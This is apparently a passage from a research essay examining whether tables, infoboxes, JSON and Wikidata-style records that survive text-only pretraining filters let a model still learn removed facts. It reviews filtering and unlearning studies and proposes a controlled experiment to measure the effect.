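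None of these researchers tested facts that remained only in records. The WMDP-Bio questions are mostly about findings and techniques that scientists discuss in papers. A model could do badly on them and still have memorized measurements from a table.

### Two hundred sentences removed, thirty records left

Suppose a developer wants a model to know nothing about Maren Tolvik. The corpus gives her birthplace in 200 sentences and 30 records. A text-only filter removes all 200 sentences and leaves these records:

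| Number | Form of the record |
|---|---|
| 12 | Copies of one CSV file with her name, birth year, birthplace and occupation |
| 8 | Copies of her infobox on pages without the article |
| 4 | JSON entries with her name and the label `born_in`, each in a different layout |
| 6 | Statements made up of Wikidata-style codes |

If a filter removes her whole Wikipedia article, it also removes the infobox, and only the infobox copies on other pages remain. The original infobox would also remain if the filter deleted only sentences.

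Removing duplicates could shrink this list a lot. If the developer keeps one copy of the CSV file and one of the infobox, only 12 of the 30 records are left, and half of those are codes. But deduplication programs usually compare whole documents or long passages, so if the twelve sites had each merged Tolvik's row into a different table, the program might keep all twelve.

The birthplace is most likely to be extractable if the duplicates stay in the data and the model trains on it several times. The labelled infoboxes and JSON entries would probably contribute most to this. The rest of the corpus also helps, because a filter for Tolvik keeps the paired examples about other people.

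The model probably couldn't recall the fact in prose if only the coded statements survived and no record linked Tolvik's code to her name. The CSV file alone would not help much if the model saw it only once or twice, or learned to use the birth year to predict the birthplace.

Leftover records are probably a bigger problem when the removed subject is narrow, although no experiment has compared narrow and broad subjects. A developer who removes medicine also removes most of the sentences that explain medical terms. If a table with a column called `contraindication` remained, the model might memorize its cells without being able to understand a question about them. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could repeat medical words from a question but almost always misused them. One answered that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Removing one person, by contrast, leaves the model's understanding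 of birthplaces intact.

### Ways to catch the records

The cheapest remedy is to search every format for the same people and things. The developer lists all of Tolvik's names, spellings and codes, and removes every record that contains one. This matching can run on ordinary processors instead of the expensive chips that run classifiers.

The main drawback of filtering by the subject's name is that it also removes harmless text. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, removed 500 facts from a Persian web corpus in two ways. Deleting the sentences that named both the subject and the object of a fact removed 0.61% of the text, while deleting every sentence that named the subject removed 8.50%, about 14 times as much. The subjects included some famous people and places, so the loss would be much smaller for an obscure person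 like Tolvik.

Matching also misses copies with different formatting. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a family of French and English models, searched web data for leaked test questions and missed some for this reason. Chen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding a list of names to their classifier. They suggest the classifier already caught most of the documents with those names. But they measured the benefit with general questions about weapons, so they could have missed names that occurred only in data files.

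Another remedy is to turn records into sentences before classifying them. A program would combine each row with its column names, so Tolvik's row would become "Maren Tolvik's birthplace is Osterhalm". The classifier would then score a sentence, which is closer to its training examples. The developer would keep or delete the original record based on that score, but would not train the model on the sentence, because that would make the fact easier to learn.

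The computing power needed depends on what writes the sentences. At 15 tokens each, Wikidata's 16 billion records would come to 240 billion tokens. Running a model on a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a classifier the size of ModernBERT-Large, which has 395 million parameters, would need about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations to read them. That is 0.6% of the computing power that O'Brien and colleagues used to train one of their models. If a 70-billion-parameter model wrote the sentences, the writing alone would take about 3.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, slightly more than the training run. Simple templates are therefore the practical choice for a large database, even if some of the sentences are clumsy. Templates can't help when a column has an unclear name such as `loc1`, and they need a program that can find the right header for every row.

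Dropping all data files takes almost no computing power, but it also removes their harmless facts and many examples of how CSV and JSON work. A model trained without them might be worse at reading tables or writing structured output, though none of these experiments measured this. The training data would still contain tables on web pages, infoboxes and constants in source code.

If a database has reliable categories, developers can remove just the relevant ones. Biologists already do this with models trained on genetic and protein sequences. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of the genetic model Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and that the developers of the protein model ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. Because records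 have a fixed form, a developer who knows Tolvik's Wikidata code can delete every statement about her with one search, but can't find every paragraph about her that way. Developers need another method for copies of the data that lack the codes or category labels.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to limit the damage from text that a filter misses, without having to find that text. The researchers set aside a small part of a model for the unwanted subject, let text labelled as belonging to that subject change only that part, and erased that part after training. In one experiment, they trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. Spanish text that they had deliberately left unlabelled still mostly changed the part they later erased.

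A missed record might end up there too, but only if the model processes it much like the labelled prose. That might happen with a row containing Tolvik's name, but probably not with a line of codes. Shilov and colleagues didn't test records. When they removed biology from a small model (254 million parameters) trained on Wikipedia, their method needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same level of general knowledge.

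Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the most medical documents out of FineWeb-Edu, up to 20% of its tokens. Every 50 training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. To match an unfiltered model's predictions of medical papers, the resulting model, with about a billion parameters, needed 20 times as much further training on such papers as a model with filtering alone. It also became worse at medical text that they had not used in these steps, so the effect might extend to facts in records the filter leaves behind, though they didn't test this. The method slightly increased errors on general text and made the model somewhat worse at biology, the closest subject they wanted to keep.

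### How much the leftovers matter

There is a good case that leftover records matter little. All of O'Brien and colleagues' filters brought scores down to chance when answers were scored separately, although none was designed for tables. Much dangerous knowledge is about how and why something works, which a row of values rarely explains. Many records also appear too rarely for a model to memorize.

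Sentences that a filter misses by mistake may be a worse problem than the records it leaves in. In tests on labelled documents, O'Brien and colleagues' word list caught about 98% of the hazardous ones. A filter that caught the same share of the 200 sentences about Tolvik would leave four. A model could learn more about her birthplace from four differently worded sentences than from a dozen copies of one row, so a developer with limited time might do better to look for the missed sentences.

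Keeping the record out of the training data protects only against people who don't already have it. Someone who has it can put it in the prompt, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions about hazardous biology well when given a passage with the answer.

A small amount of missed text can undo much of a filter's effect. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment with Spanish, filtered models became much better at Spanish when the filter missed even a small share of the stories. The missed stories were complete and had the same form as the removed ones, and learning a language is different from learning a single fact. Still, the result suggests that a filter that catches 95% of the text may not prevent 95% of the learning.

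A filter that can't recognize tables also makes systematic errors rather than random ones. Rathi and Radford simulated poor classifiers by flipping labels at random, and found that even small increases in error made filtering much less effective. Random errors leave a few scattered mentions of many facts, but a filter that misses all tables leaves every table that records a given fact, including all the copies and layouts that help a model memorize and extract it. An average error rate doesn't show this difference, because a filter could miss every table and still catch 98% of the documents if tables are only 2% of them.

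Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse in models capable enough to learn from the few examples the filter misses. Their largest model was far smaller than current commercial ones.

These arguments mostly apply to different subjects. For a broad technical field, leftover records are probably a minor problem compared with leftover prose, because a model needs explanations as well as values. But sometimes the developer wants to keep the model from learning specific values, such as a person's address, a product's composition or a machine's specifications, and these are usually in records. A developer who has filtered out only prose has little basis for claiming that the model doesn't know them.

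### Removing facts and testing again

Oji and colleagues' Persian experiment is a good template for measuring how much the records the filter misses contribute. To test whether a language model can use facts it learned in English when asked in Persian, they had to make sure it had not learned the same facts from Persian text.

The researchers started with a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and code, and continued training copies of it on different versions of a Persian web corpus. They chose 500 facts, written as triples, and listed the different ways of writing each name in Persian. One version lacked the sentences that named both the subject and the object of a fact. Another lacked every sentence that named the subject. In a third, they replaced those sentences with neutral ones that used the name but did not reveal the fact. As a control, they removed a similar amount of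 text at random but kept every sentence that named a subject or object from the 500 facts.

To test a fact, they put the right answer and four wrong ones into Persian sentences and checked which the model found most probable. In the hard test, the wrong answers were similar to the right one, such as other Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace. In the easy test, they picked the wrong answers at random from other facts of the same type. The percentages correct were:

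| Persian training text | Hard test | Easy test |
|---|---|---|
| None (English model) | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| Full corpus | 46.6 | 61.6 |
| Without sentences naming both subject and object | 40.0 | 54.2 |
| Without sentences naming the subject | 32.4 | 42.4 |
| Subject's sentences replaced by neutral ones | 28.0 | 35.2 |
| Random text removed | 47.2 | 61.4 |

Training on the full corpus raised the hard score by 20.6 points. Removing every sentence that stated both halves of a fact reduced that gain by only 6.6 points. Some of the remaining gain could have come from English, but the model also did better than the English model on facts that it got wrong when asked in English. Oji and colleagues think it learned these facts from passages that name the subject in one sentence and the object in another.

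An infobox has the same structure, with the name in the page title and the birthplace several lines below. A filter that looks for both in one sentence would miss the pair. The researchers didn't examine the form of the leftover text, so tables and infoboxes may not have contributed to this result.

A direct test for records would need four versions of an English corpus:

| Version | Sentences stating the chosen facts | Records of the chosen facts |
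|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | kept | kept |
| Text-only filtering | removed | kept |
| Complete removal | removed | removed |
| Random removal | kept | kept |

Comparing the scores after text-only filtering with those after complete removal would show how much the model had learned from the leftover records. Removing the same amount of text at random would show whether the loss of text alone changes the scores. Paired examples about other subjects should stay in all four versions, because they would stay in a real corpus.

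Researchers would have to train each copy from scratch, since a model that had already learned the facts could answer without the records. With the model size and amount of text that Oji and colleagues used, each copy would take about 2.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, less than 1% of the number needed to train one of O'Brien and colleagues' models. Larger models may need fewer records, so the test would be worth repeating with them.

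The copy trained after complete removal is needed because even a model that never saw the facts gets some answers right. In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, a 2025 study of knowledge removal methods, a model trained without a set of facts about invented authors still produced a considerable number of those facts, probably because they resembled facts it had learned.

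The test should also include hard wrong answers, though open questions would be better. Oji and colleagues' scores were up to 15 points higher when the wrong answers were random, because a model can often guess that someone with a Persian name was born in Iran.

Five hundred facts may be too few to detect the effect of a few leftover records. With scores around 30%, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly 6 points between two models, and the effect could be smaller than that. With 2,000 facts, the margin would be about 3 points. A larger set would also let researchers compare facts that survive only in infoboxes with facts that survive only in CSV rows or code, and count how many records of each kind a model needs before it can answer.
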